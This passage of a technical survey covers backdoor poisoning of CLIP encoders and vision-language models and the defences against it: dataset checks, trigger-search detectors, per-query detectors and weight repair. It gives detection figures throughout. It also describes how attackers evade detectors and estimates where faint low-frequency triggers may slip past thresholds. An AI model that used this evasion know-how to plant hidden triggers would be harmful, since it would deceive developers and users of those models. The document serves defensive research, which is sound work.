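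The check took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips, or one chip-hour, excluding the roughly 100 chip-hours of pretraining that produce the vectors. The check compares each image only with its own batch, so computing time should grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. For 400 million pairs, the check would take about 170 chip-hours, and pretraining with the same small network and settings would take about 17,000. The developer would then have to pretrain the real encoder on the filtered data.

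Huang and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the training and adds the poisoned images' outlier scores to the loss. The AUROC rose from 0.9986 to 1.000. They explain that this penalty can make an image look ordinary among one set of neighbours but not among every random batch the defender might draw.

The check also found suspicious images in the original, unpoisoned dataset, including 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes that shared a single caption. Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would move any image towards that caption, and found one that worked on 92 per cent of ImageNet photographs. A similar search on a public CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs reached 99 per cent. They call this an unintentional backdoor. As a control, they searched for a pattern for "great white shark", which reached 45 per cent in one run and 13 per cent in another. The comparison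 is uneven because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark search from random values.

Natural backdoors complicate checks on finished encoders, because a search for a trigger may find one in a model that nobody attacked. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found backdoor-like features in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP. Their detector separates these from planted backdoors by examining how the loss changes around the recovered feature. It covers only text encoders, and LLaVA-type VLMs do not use CLIP's text encoder.

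### Checking captions, and poisoning without captions

Another way to find poisoned pairs is to measure how well each caption fits its image. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap heavily. Its method, CASCADE, uses a captioning model to predict the vector that a fitting caption would have. It flags a pair as suspicious if the image matches this prediction much better than it matches the real caption.

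Because poisoned captions all describe the same target, CASCADE then compares each undecided caption with those of the most suspicious pairs and keeps the pair only if its caption is sufficiently different. With 0.5 per cent of Conceptual Captions poisoned, its AUROC averaged 0.987 across attacks, and it had to flag 5.8 per cent of clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. CASCADE never examines the trigger's shape, so a low-frequency trigger should give an attacker little advantage. The method should have more trouble with poisoned images whose captions are true.

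Poisoned images are harder to detect when the data is unlabelled. Li and colleagues tested detectors designed for labelled data on contrastive learning from images alone, with a trigger like CTRL's. One detector isolates the training images whose loss drops fastest. When it isolated 1 per cent of the data, it caught 92.8 per cent of the poisoned images in labelled training but only 2.4 per cent in contrastive learning. Another detector looks for two groups within a class. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 66.5 per cent of the poisoned images in labelled training and 28 per cent in contrastive learning.

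They attribute these failures to the attack, which works by mixing the features of triggered images with those of the target class. This mixing would put clean images of the target class close to a poisoned image, so Huang and colleagues' distance check might do worse here than on image-caption pairs. The trigger in Li and colleagues' tests was not low-frequency.

### How DECREE searches an encoder

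*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DECREE, a detection method for a defender who has an encoder but no labels, no knowledge of the attacker's target and little or none of the pretraining data. A backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same vector, and DECREE uses this to detect the backdoor. In one example, adding the trigger to random photographs raised the average similarity between their vectors from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean one.

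DECREE does not know the trigger, so it searches for a pattern with the same effect. It starts from a random pattern $t$ and a mask $a$, which gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. The altered image is

$$
x'=(1-a)\,x+a\,t
$$

The search applies the same pattern and mask to a batch of unrelated images, computes their vectors, and measures the average pairwise similarity. It adjusts $a$ and $t$ to make the mask as small as possible while keeping this average above 0.99. A clean encoder gives unrelated images dissimilar vectors, so the search has to cover much of the picture to reach that similarity, while a small pattern is enough for a backdoored encoder.

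To compare encoders with different input sizes, DECREE divides the total of the mask by its largest possible value. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours has 3,072 values. For an encoder with a white square of 10 by 10 pixels as its trigger, the mask added up to 113.99, so the score was

$$
\frac{113.99}{3072}\approx 0.037
$$

DECREE flags any encoder that scores below 0.1. The real trigger covers 300 of the 3,072 values, or about 0.098, and the search found a pattern less than half that size. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. Even when the trigger was a square covering 19 per cent of the image, the score was 0.049.

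In tests, DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. The three it missed came from attacks that pull triggered images towards captions, which gives the images several slightly different targets instead of one. The search took 15 to 20 seconds for each of the small encoders that were timed. All the encoders tested were ResNets, not the vision transformers that most VLMs use, and all the triggers were patches.

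An attacker who knows the detection method can train the encoder to represent triggered images less similarly. As Feng and colleagues gave this goal more weight in training, the detection score rose from 0.056 to 0.140, high enough to escape detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7 to 69.9 per cent. BadVision later avoided detection without such a drop by training against decoy noise.

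### A smooth wave in a search for small patterns

Feng and colleagues did not test DECREE on a low-frequency trigger. They tested it on CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole image, and DECREE missed it with a score of about 0.23. They also tried to plant two other image-wide triggers, a slight warp and a faint pattern that differs for each image, but neither worked better than chance.

A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), says that triggers spread across pixels or hidden in frequency bands are much harder to detect than patches. However, it does not follow that a faint wave always exceeds DECREE's size limit. Suppose the mask has the same value $a$ everywhere and the pattern is a wave that runs from black to white. Blending it in adds a wave of amplitude $a/2$ and slightly fades the photograph. An amplitude of 8 brightness levels therefore needs

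$$
a=\frac{2\times 8}{255}\approx 0.063
$$

which is below the threshold of 0.1. A wave of 20 levels, the strength SIG used on traffic signs, needs 0.157 and would escape. The threshold corresponds to about 13 levels. By this calculation, which no experiment has checked, the search could flag an encoder with a faint smooth trigger if it found the wave.

CTRL's result suggests that the search may miss the trigger. One possible reason is that the search requires the vectors of altered images to be 99 per cent similar. If the trigger moves images into the target class without making their vectors nearly identical, the trigger itself fails this requirement, and the search has to look for a larger one. Another possible reason is that penalising the size of the mask favours a few strongly altered pixels over many slightly altered ones. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) give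 this second explanation for why such searches fail on faint image-wide triggers.

Related searches have had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest trigger for each class of a classifier, gave a CTRL-like backdoor a score of 0.72 in Li and colleagues' tests, far below its detection threshold of 2. *InverTune* (2025) also uses a mask and a pattern, and reports that it can reconstruct triggers that cover the whole image.

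### CLIP-Inspector

Jindal and colleagues designed their method for a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's classes. The provider uses prompt tuning, which keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains a small network. For each image, this network generates extra tokens that CLIP's text encoder processes along with the class names. A dishonest provider can plant the backdoor in this network, so checking the encoder cannot reveal it.

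CLIP-Inspector takes 50 possible target classes and searches for a trigger for each. It may change every colour value in the image, but by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels. If $l_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $\delta$ the pattern, the search lowers

$$
-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

over a set $D$ of unlabelled images. This raises the score of class $c$ above that of its strongest competitor. After 32 steps, the method records how often the pattern works on other images and how low the loss was on average. A planted target class should combine a high success rate with a low loss. CLIP-Inspector flags the model if one class stands at least two standard deviations above the average of all the classes.

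The defender needs no images from the company's task, because the trigger activates the backdoor on almost any picture. Jindal and colleagues searched with 1,000 photographs from a public collection, none showing the classes under test. For one attack, the recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.3 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent when the search used images from the task. With 100 photographs, the average fell to 60 per cent.

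CLIP-Inspector was tested on 50 models, with one clean and four backdoored models trained on each of ten datasets. It classified 47 correctly, missing two backdoored models and flagging one clean one. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for a method that counts altered pixels. The errors came from datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft and textures.

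The four triggers were faint noise across the whole image, a visible blended pattern, faint changes to 3 per cent of the pixels, and a slight warp. None was designed to be low-frequency. The noise trigger comes from the BadCLIP attack, which is unrelated to the earlier attack of the same name. The search found the correct target class in all ten models with the blended pattern, even though that pattern changed some pixel values by 40 levels or more, at least ten times the search's limit. It did worst on the warp, finding the correct class in eight of ten models.

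To simulate an attacker who knows how CLIP-Inspector works, Jindal and colleagues trained the noise backdoor to ignore slightly altered versions of its trigger. This lowered the attack's ASR from 99 to 64 per cent. They report that CLIP-Inspector still caught eight of the ten models, against nine for the ordinary attack. They excluded one model because its recovered trigger worked less than half the time, but the same rule would exclude the textures model, at 31.5 per cent, which leaves seven. The alterations were random, and Liu and Zhang found random decoys much less effective than optimised ones against DECREE, so an attacker who optimised the alterations might do better.

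Jindal and colleagues also backdoored CLIP's image encoder itself, using visible patterns as triggers, and ran the search unchanged. It flagged all three backdoored encoders, though the trigger it recovered for one worked only 62 per cent of the time. This test is closer to a VLM developer's situation, but the search still needs a list of possible targets and may miss one that is not on the list, such as a particular scene.

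CLIP-Inspector may also miss smooth triggers because its search limits how much a trigger can change colour values. The low-frequency images in Prodhan and colleagues' band test changed them by more than twice that limit on average. CLIP-Inspector's success with the blended pattern suggests that a weaker substitute can be enough, but Prodhan and colleagues' backdoor usually failed when they weakened its trigger.

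A defender who expects a smooth trigger could search only among low-frequency patterns. This search would have far fewer values to adjust, so it could allow stronger changes to the image without finding an effective noise pattern for every class. Neither DECREE nor CLIP-Inspector restricts its search in this way.

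## Detecting triggered images when the model is in use

A developer who cannot rule out a backdoor beforehand can still examine each image that a user submits. Defences of this kind do not change the model's weights, but either reject a suspicious image or neutralise the suspected trigger before the model answers. STRIP and Beatrix work this way, and gave mixed results against the frequency trigger of Prodhan and colleagues. The check runs on every query, and with each false alarm a user loses either the answer or part of the image.

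A small patch is comparatively easy to find because it sits in one place and draws the model's attention there. A smooth trigger spreads across the whole image, so a defence can detect it only through its effect on the encoder's features or on the language model's attention. Researchers have tested newer defences on several triggers that cover the whole image, but apparently not on SIG's stripes or any other deliberately low-frequency pattern.

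### Masking more and more of the image

BackdoorIDS needs only the suspect encoder and the incoming image. It divides the image into 256 patches and masks them one after another in random order, using the encoder to compute the image's features after each step. It stops when three-quarters of the patches are masked, because beyond that point the features of clean images also change abruptly.

According to *BackdoorIDS*, a backdoored encoder attends almost entirely to the trigger when an image contains one, so masking a few patches barely changes the image's features. Once the masks cover enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working, attention returns to the rest of the image, and the features change abruptly. The features of a clean image change gradually as more patches are masked.

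To find the jump, the method takes the first five feature vectors, which come from the original image and the versions with one to four masked patches. It multiplies their average cosine distance by a fixed factor, 50 for CLIP encoders and 5 for small ResNets, to set the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links vectors within that distance of each other. For example, if the average distance is 0.001 for a triggered image and 0.01 for a clean one, a factor of 50 gives radii of 0.05 and 0.5. A jump of 0.3 then splits the triggered sequence into two clusters but leaves the clean sequence in one. The method flags any image whose sequence forms more than one cluster.

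Five per cent of the test images were triggered and the rest were clean. DRUPE, one of the attacks, trains the encoder to mix the features of triggered images with those of clean ones.

| Attack | Encoder | Trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | White square | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | White square | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | Optimised patch | 93.1% | 28.4% |
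| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Optimised patch | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | Faint noise across the whole image | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The images that the method missed were often harmless because the trigger failed on them. With DRUPE, the trigger worked on 90 per cent of the images the method caught but only 49 per cent of those it missed.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. In the LLaVA test, the method flagged 97 of 100 triggered photographs and about 450 of 1,900 clean ones, so fewer than one in five flagged images carried the trigger. When *BackdoorIDS* counted each rejected image as a failed caption, the clean caption score fell from 85.3 to 68.7. Using 64 larger patches instead of 256 cut the false alarm rate on CLIP ViT-B/32 from 25.8 to 6.7 per cent, but also reduced detection from 95.8 to 86.4 per cent. The check added 3.2 seconds to LLaVA's 9.9-second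 response time.

The BadVision row shows the published test closest to a low-frequency backdoor in a VLM's encoder. The attacker altered the encoder, the trigger was not confined to one part of the image, and the detector ran on a complete VLM. But BadVision's trigger is optimised noise, which need not be smooth as a low-frequency trigger is.

A rough calculation shows how masking would affect a slow wave. Suppose the masked patches are black and the photograph is mid-grey on average. The black patches then add random slow brightness waves of their own. If a share $m$ of the patches is masked, the typical amplitude of these waves at any one low frequency is $16\sqrt{m(1-m)}$ brightness levels. A trigger wave of 8 levels meanwhile shrinks to $8(1-m)$. The two are equal when

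$$
16\sqrt{m(1-m)}=8(1-m)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\tfrac{1}{5}
$$

After four masked patches, the random waves have reached about 2 levels and the trigger is still at 7.9. The trigger would probably stay active during the steps that set the radius and be lost in the noise long before the sequence ends, which is the pattern BackdoorIDS looks for. But the features might return to normal gradually instead of abruptly, and DBSCAN would then find only one cluster. An encoder might also detect the shading directly from the uncovered patches, which would keep the trigger active longer.

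On CLIP ViT-B/32, detection broke down when the JPEG quality dropped below 40, which *BackdoorIDS* attributes to the loss of fine detail. Smooth triggers withstand compression well, so an attacker might compress an image heavily to weaken the detector while keeping the backdoor active.

### Rebuilding the image from its features

A backdoored encoder gives a triggered photograph of a cat the features of something else, such as an aeroplane. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) detects this mismatch by training a decoder to reconstruct the original image from the encoder's features. For the triggered cat, the decoder might produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or a meaningless image, and either would differ clearly from the input.

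Features alone do not record enough detail to rebuild a picture, so the decoder also gets a few visible patches of the original. During training, DeDe hides 90 per cent of the patches. When checking an image, it hides 99 per cent, so that the result depends almost entirely on the features. If $f'(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, $b(x)$ for the visible patches and $h$ for the decoder, the error is

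$$
\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h\big(f'(x),\,b(x)\big)\big\rVert^2
$$

DeDe flags an image if its error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training. The training images need no labels and may include a few poisoned ones. Training on 50,000 small images took about 70 minutes on one graphics card.

DeDe does not assume that the trigger has a location or captures attention. The error comes from false content in the decoder's reconstruction, so a smooth trigger should be as easy to catch as a patch if it moves the features equally far towards another kind of picture. It does not matter whether the decoder reproduces a faint wave, because a wave of 8 brightness levels changes the average squared error by only about 0.0005 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

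The closest test used CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image but lies in high frequencies. On an even mix of clean and triggered images, DeDe's AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.981 for BadEncoder, 0.997 for DRUPE, and 1.0 for Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP. Hou and colleagues adjusted DeDe specifically for CTRL by hiding fewer patches in training and adding noise images to cover regions of the feature space that ordinary images don't. A defender who didn't know the attack would have had no reason to make these changes. When only 1 per cent of the images carried CTRL's trigger, DeDe caught 90 per cent of them and flagged 19 per cent of the clean ones.

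Detection accuracy also depends on the images used to train the decoder. Against BadCLIP, the AUROC was 0.925 with a decoder trained on ImageNet, which the attack had also used, and 0.798 with one trained on the unrelated STL-10 dataset.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on ResNet-18 encoders and CLIP ViT-B/16, but not on a VLM. *BackdoorIDS* reports a test of DeDe against BadVision in LLaVA-1.5, using a decoder trained on STL-10. DeDe caught 7 per cent of the triggered photographs and flagged 30 per cent of the clean ones, so flagging 30 per cent of all images at random would have caught more. *BackdoorIDS* attributes this to the difficulty of reconstructing complex photographs. In the tests in *Poison-then-Hide*, DeDe rejected most clean images. A decoder trained on larger and more varied photographs might do better with a VLM, but no published result shows this.

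### Repainting a suspect region

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which looks for the part of the image that carries the trigger and paints over it. CLIPGuard needs CLIP's output vectors and similarity scores but not its weights. A developer can get the vectors and scores from a copy of the encoder or from a service that returns vectors, but not from a hosted VLM that returns only text.

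CLIPGuard first divides the image into a grid, by default 8 by 8 cells, and masks one cell at a time. Cells whose removal moves CLIP's vector a long way are suspect. Within those cells, an image-segmentation model called SAM outlines the separate objects and shapes. CLIPGuard then fills in each outlined region to match its surroundings and gives the region the score

$$
\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat{x}_s)-f(x)\rVert+\beta\,\Delta\text{Sim}_s
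$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $\hat{x}_s$ is the image with region $s$ filled in, and $\Delta\text{Sim}_s$ is the resulting drop in similarity to the captions that CLIP had ranked highest. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the parts of the score. A high score means that the region was largely responsible for the image's apparent meaning. CLIPGuard then keeps the filled-in version and passes it to CLIP. The process took 0.16 seconds for a small image and 0.95 seconds for a larger one.

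Although the method assumes a localised trigger, it also worked on the Blended trigger, a half-transparent overlay. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy planted the backdoors by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 with 10 per cent of the images poisoned. On STL-10, the method cut the ASR for Blended from 97.3 to 6.2 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.6 to 84.3 per cent. On Imagenette, it cut the ASR from 99.4 to 5.9 per cent. The Imagenette results need some caution because the undefended model's clean accuracy was only 57.7 per cent, surprisingly low for ten ImageNet classes chosen to be easy.

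Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain why repainting one region defeats an overlay. If the overlay contains a recognisable shape, the encoder may rely mainly on that shape, which SAM can outline.

A low-frequency trigger spreads across the whole image, so masking one of 64 cells removes less than 2 per cent of it. The cells that stand out would probably be those containing the photograph's main object. Filling in a masked region could even restore the trigger. For small images, CLIPGuard computes each missing pixel as a weighted average of known pixels nearby, which still carry the wave. A wave that changes little over 28 pixels, the width of one cell, would continue almost unbroken across the gap. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test stripes, warping or frequency-based triggers, or any VLM.

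### Attention between image and text tokens

The remaining approach examines the language model instead of the encoder. When a language model writes a token, each of its layers assigns weights, called attention, to all earlier tokens. Each layer computes several sets of these weights in parallel units called heads. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that in backdoored VLMs, triggered images take attention away from the user's question. The CleanSight defence is built on this finding.

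For layer $\ell$ and head $h$, CleanSight computes the ratio

$$
S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{j}}{\sum_{j\in\text{question}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{j}}
$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention that the latest token gives to token $j$. If a head gives 10 per cent of its attention to the image and 40 per cent to the question, the ratio is 0.25. If a trigger reverses these shares, the ratio is 4. CleanSight collects the ratios from three middle layers, where image and text information mostly combine, and compares them with the averages and spreads for about 200 clean examples. It flags an input that deviates more than 99 per cent of the clean examples do.

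For a flagged image, CleanSight finds the image tokens that receive unusually high attention from any head and blocks attention to them in all later layers. The model then generates its answer from the remaining tokens and the information already extracted by the earlier layers.

The table gives results for two triggers that cover the whole image. Blended is the Hello Kitty overlay that *BackdoorVLM* also used, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The attacker trained each model's projector on 3,000 examples. In the LLaVA tests, half of those examples were poisoned.

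| Model | Test | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Questions (VQAv2) | Blended | 100% | 0% | 67.1, 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Questions (OK-VQA) | Blended | 100% | 2.7% | 57.6, 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions (COCO) | Blended | 99.6% | 0% | 125.4, 124.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions (COCO) | WaNet | 98.8% | 0.4% | 126.9, 126.9 |
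| Qwen2-VL 7B | Questions (VQAv2) | Blended | 100% | 0% | 74.6, 69.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Questions (VQAv2) | Blended | 100% | 0% | 81.9, 81.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Questions (VQAv2) | Blended | 100% | 0% | 87.7, 87.0 |

The WaNet result provides little evidence about smooth triggers. According to the supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, the warp has 224 control points along each side, so the distortion can change direction every pixel or two in LLaVA's 336-pixel images. The Blended result is more informative because part of the overlay is smooth.

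CleanSight does not need the trigger to be in one place. Blended spreads the extra attention over more tokens than a patch trigger does, so the defence has to block tokens at a lower threshold to neutralise it completely. The default threshold of 0.0001 is low enough. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 tokens, and a head that spreads 6 per cent of its attention evenly over them exceeds the threshold on every one. By this calculation, CleanSight may block most of a flagged image from the middle layers onward.

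In ablation tests, LLaVA's clean score in the Blended test dropped from 68.4 to 53.9 when the defence blocked tokens in every image without first checking for a trigger. Blocking a random 90 per cent of the tokens left the Blended backdoor fully active, so the remaining tenth carried enough of the image-wide trigger to activate it. The defence therefore needs to use attention to choose which tokens to block.

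A low-frequency trigger might spread attention even more evenly than Blended does. In one test, the attacker trained the backdoor with a penalty for uneven attention across the image, and CleanSight still reduced Blended's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.6 to 0 per cent. When the attacker poisoned only 1 per cent of the examples, CleanSight reduced Blended's ASR from 87.5 to 2.7 per cent. It wrongly flagged at most 8 per cent of clean images in these tests.

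Backdoors that leave most of the answer accurate are harder to catch. TrojVLM inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise correct caption and shifts attention only slightly. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that TrojVLM still succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time against CleanSight and 50 per cent against another attention-based defence, which Jiang, Liang and colleagues describe in *PurMM*. Both defences fully blocked a plain patch. Prodhan and colleagues also insert a phrase into an accurate answer, so their frequency trigger may be closer to TrojVLM than to Blended in this respect, but nobody appears to have tested CleanSight on it. Checking every query also adds overhead. Yang and colleagues calculate that their own defence, which repairs the weights once, has less total overhead than CleanSight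 after 68 queries.

CleanSight assumes a clean encoder, which is its main limitation against backdoors planted in pretraining. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* argues that a developer can compare the encoder with the official release and notice any change. That comparison won't reveal the backdoor if the official release was itself poisoned in pretraining.

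The attention signal might also be missing. In the attacks that CleanSight stopped, the attacker had trained the projector, or small added weights in the language model, to respond to the trigger. With a BadVision-type backdoor, the projector and language model may both be clean, and they receive features much like those of an ordinary picture of the target. The language model would probably still attend to the user's question, and BadVision's false answers do fit the question. CleanSight would probably measure a normal attention ratio and let the image through. BackdoorIDS examines the encoder's features, so it does not depend on this signal.

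## Removing the backdoor

Detectors that examine each incoming image leave the backdoor in the model's weights. A developer can instead try to remove it, either by repairing the encoder before building a VLM or by changing the instruction tuning. The developer rarely has any triggered images, so most repair methods have to weaken the backdoor using only clean data.

### Fine-tuning the encoder on clean pairs

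The simplest repair is to train the encoder further on image-caption pairs that the developer trusts. No clean pair contains the trigger, so CLIP's loss gives the encoder little reason to change its response to it. *CleanCLIP* therefore adds two terms to the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\right)
$$

The image term is contrastive learning on images alone, and the text term applies the same method to captions and altered versions of them.

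In a poisoned CLIP, pictures that carry the trigger get nearly the same vector, whatever they show. The image term in the loss trains the encoder to give different pictures different vectors. Training this way on clean images also tends to reduce the trigger's influence, and the vectors of triggered images move away from those of the target captions. *CleanCLIP* also reports that backdoors weaken when a developer trains the vision encoder on labelled images.

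*Perturb and Recover* (2024) describes a more forceful method, which moves the model away from its poisoned state while restoring its normal performance. Let $S_\phi$ measure how far the image vectors have moved from those of the poisoned model, and $S_\psi$ how far the caption vectors have moved. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\left[\min(S_\phi,\tau)+\min(S_\psi,\tau)\right]
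$$

Training lowers this loss by increasing both distances until they reach the threshold $\tau$. Beyond that point the subtracted part is constant, so only CLIP's loss still affects training. The method assumes that a large enough move breaks the link between trigger and caption, whatever the trigger looks like. Training on the clean pairs then restores the correct links but not the false one.

*InverTune* compares these two methods with its own on the same backdoored models. The attacks started from OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, with "mushroom" as the target and a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in zero-shot classification on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets.

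| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG's stripes | 82.6% (58.3%) | 55.6% (54.4%) | 36.7% (51.4%) | 22.9% (52.0%) | 0.3% (54.3%) |
| Blended picture | 96.4% (58.7%) | 64.1% (54.6%) | 52.4% (51.4%) | 0.2% (54.2%) | 0.1% (53.5%) |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 96.2% (58.6%) | 58.4% (54.6%) | 25.0% (51.5%) | 4.5% (53.9%) | 0.1% (54.8%) |
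| BadEncoder | 80.1% (53.1%) | 19.7% (56.0%) | 5.2% (55.3%) | 2.3% (54.3%) | 1.0% (55.8%) |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% (58.3%) | 86.0% (54.2%) | 75.2% (54.2%) | 17.8% (51.0%) | 0.5% (55.3%) |

The blended picture still worked more than half the time after CleanCLIP, while Perturb and Recover removed it almost completely. SIG's stripes, the closest of these triggers to a low-frequency one, were harder to remove. They still worked 23 per cent of the time after Perturb and Recover, which also lowered clean accuracy by about six points. The defences ranked in the same order when the model had to retrieve captions for COCO photographs. There, the stripes' ASR fell from 97.4 per cent to 38.7 with CleanCLIP, 31.1 with Perturb and Recover and 1.1 with InverTune.

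Both fine-tuning methods used about 500,000 clean examples in this comparison, ten times as many as InverTune. They also did worse on some vision transformers, the type of network in most VLM encoders. On CLIP ViT-B/32, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 79.4 per cent after CleanCLIP and 76.4 per cent after Perturb and Recover. On ViT-B/16 the figures were 80.3 and 18.1 per cent. CleanCLIP barely weakened BadCLIP++, whose attacker also controls the training.

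### Reconstructing the trigger

InverTune first works out what the attacker was aiming at, then builds a substitute for the trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it.

To find the attacker's target class, the method searches for a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any class. In a backdoored model, the pattern it finds tends to push images into the target class. When the target was "mushroom", the pattern raised the share of images classified as mushrooms by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for agaric, a similar fungus.

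The method then reconstructs a trigger for that class. Like DECREE, it adjusts a pattern and a mask, but it does so to make images match the target's caption. Penalties discourage large changes to the image's vector, visible changes to the picture and a large mask. The reconstructed trigger has to activate the same backdoor as the real one, but it can look different.

The penalty on the mask matters a great deal for triggers that cover the whole image. The table shows how often the reconstructed trigger worked as *InverTune* increased this penalty.

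| Weight of the mask penalty | Small patch | Blended picture | SIG's stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 81.7% | 94.0% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 (default) | 83.7% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.05 | 48.8% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.3% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

With the heaviest penalty, the search still recovered a patch that worked 43 per cent of the time, but it did not recover the stripes. This supports the explanation that searches such as DECREE miss image-wide triggers because they favour small ones. A defender can easily detect the problem by measuring how often the reconstructed trigger works on the suspect model, and can then lower the penalty.

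In the last step, InverTune compares the encoder's internal activations on clean images with those on images carrying the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers where they differ most and, by clustering, the neurons within those layers that respond to the trigger in a similar way. It then retrains only these neurons, with the loss

$$
\sum_{i}\big\lVert a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\big\rVert^2+\beta\,\big\lVert s(x)-s_0(x)\big\rVert^2
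$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $x$ is a clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the reconstructed trigger. The similarity between the image and its caption is $s(x)$ after the repair and $s_0(x)$ before it. The left-hand part makes the neurons respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones, and the right-hand part preserves the match between images and captions. Without the right-hand part, the repair removed the backdoor but left the model with a clean accuracy of only 0.12 per cent.

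The method depends on reconstructing the trigger. When the researchers skipped that step and retrained on the faint pattern from the target search, the stripes still activated the backdoor 58.9 per cent of the time.

InverTune used 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set and needed only 64 clean examples for the retraining. The main test also used ImageNet, and the similarity between the repair and test data may have helped to preserve accuracy. The abstract gives an average ASR reduction of 97.87 points and an accuracy loss of 3.07 points, but these figures are for BadCLIP alone. The average reduction across all six attacks was 89.88 points. On the two vision transformers, InverTune cut BadCLIP's ASR below 0.2 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by six to seven points.

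*InverTune* may fail to remove a backdoor from a VLM's encoder. The method needs CLIP's text encoder and, like CLIP-Inspector, a list of possible targets, which may not include the picture that a BadVision attacker chose. A VLM also relies on the encoder's internal features, whereas *InverTune* evaluates classification and caption retrieval. The method's loss acts directly on internal activations, so it may repair those features better than a method that trains only on CLIP's summary vectors, but the comparison above did not include a VLM.

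In Liang and colleagues' tests, the backdoor from SIG's striped trigger was strong in zero-shot classification but had no effect on a new classifier trained on the encoder's features. A repair that lowers SIG's zero-shot ASR may therefore be removing a backdoor that a new projector would not have inherited anyway. We can infer little from that result about how the same repair would handle a low-frequency trigger that imitates the features of a target picture.

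Jindal and colleagues also use a reconstructed trigger for repair. They add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the prompt network, which brings the ASR below 10 per cent.

### Subtracting the attacker's weight changes

If the developer has the weights from before the attack, a repair can use the difference between those and the suspect weights. Yang and colleagues do this with OrthoPurify, the weight-repair method they compared with CleanSight. For each weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the suspect weights minus the original ones. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into directions and ranks them by how strongly the weights changed along each.

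To learn what an ordinary update looks like, the defender briefly fine-tunes the original weights on 64 clean examples and decomposes that update in the same way. Comparing the ten strongest directions of each shows which ones belong to the backdoor. In an analysis of six attacks on LLaVA-1.5's projector, most directions of the backdoored update lay within 30 degrees of the clean one, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. OrthoPurify treats every direction beyond 50 degrees as part of the backdoor. If the columns of $D$ are these directions, the repaired weights are

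$$
W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}
$$

OrthoPurify subtracts the attacker's change along the suspicious directions and keeps the rest of the update. With the Blended trigger, it removed five of the ten directions, which held only 5.8 per cent of the update's energy (the sum of its squared values). The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.9 per cent to zero, and the caption score on clean images rose from 130.0 to 131.8. Removing five of the ten directions at random left an average ASR of 58.5 per cent, with large variation between runs.

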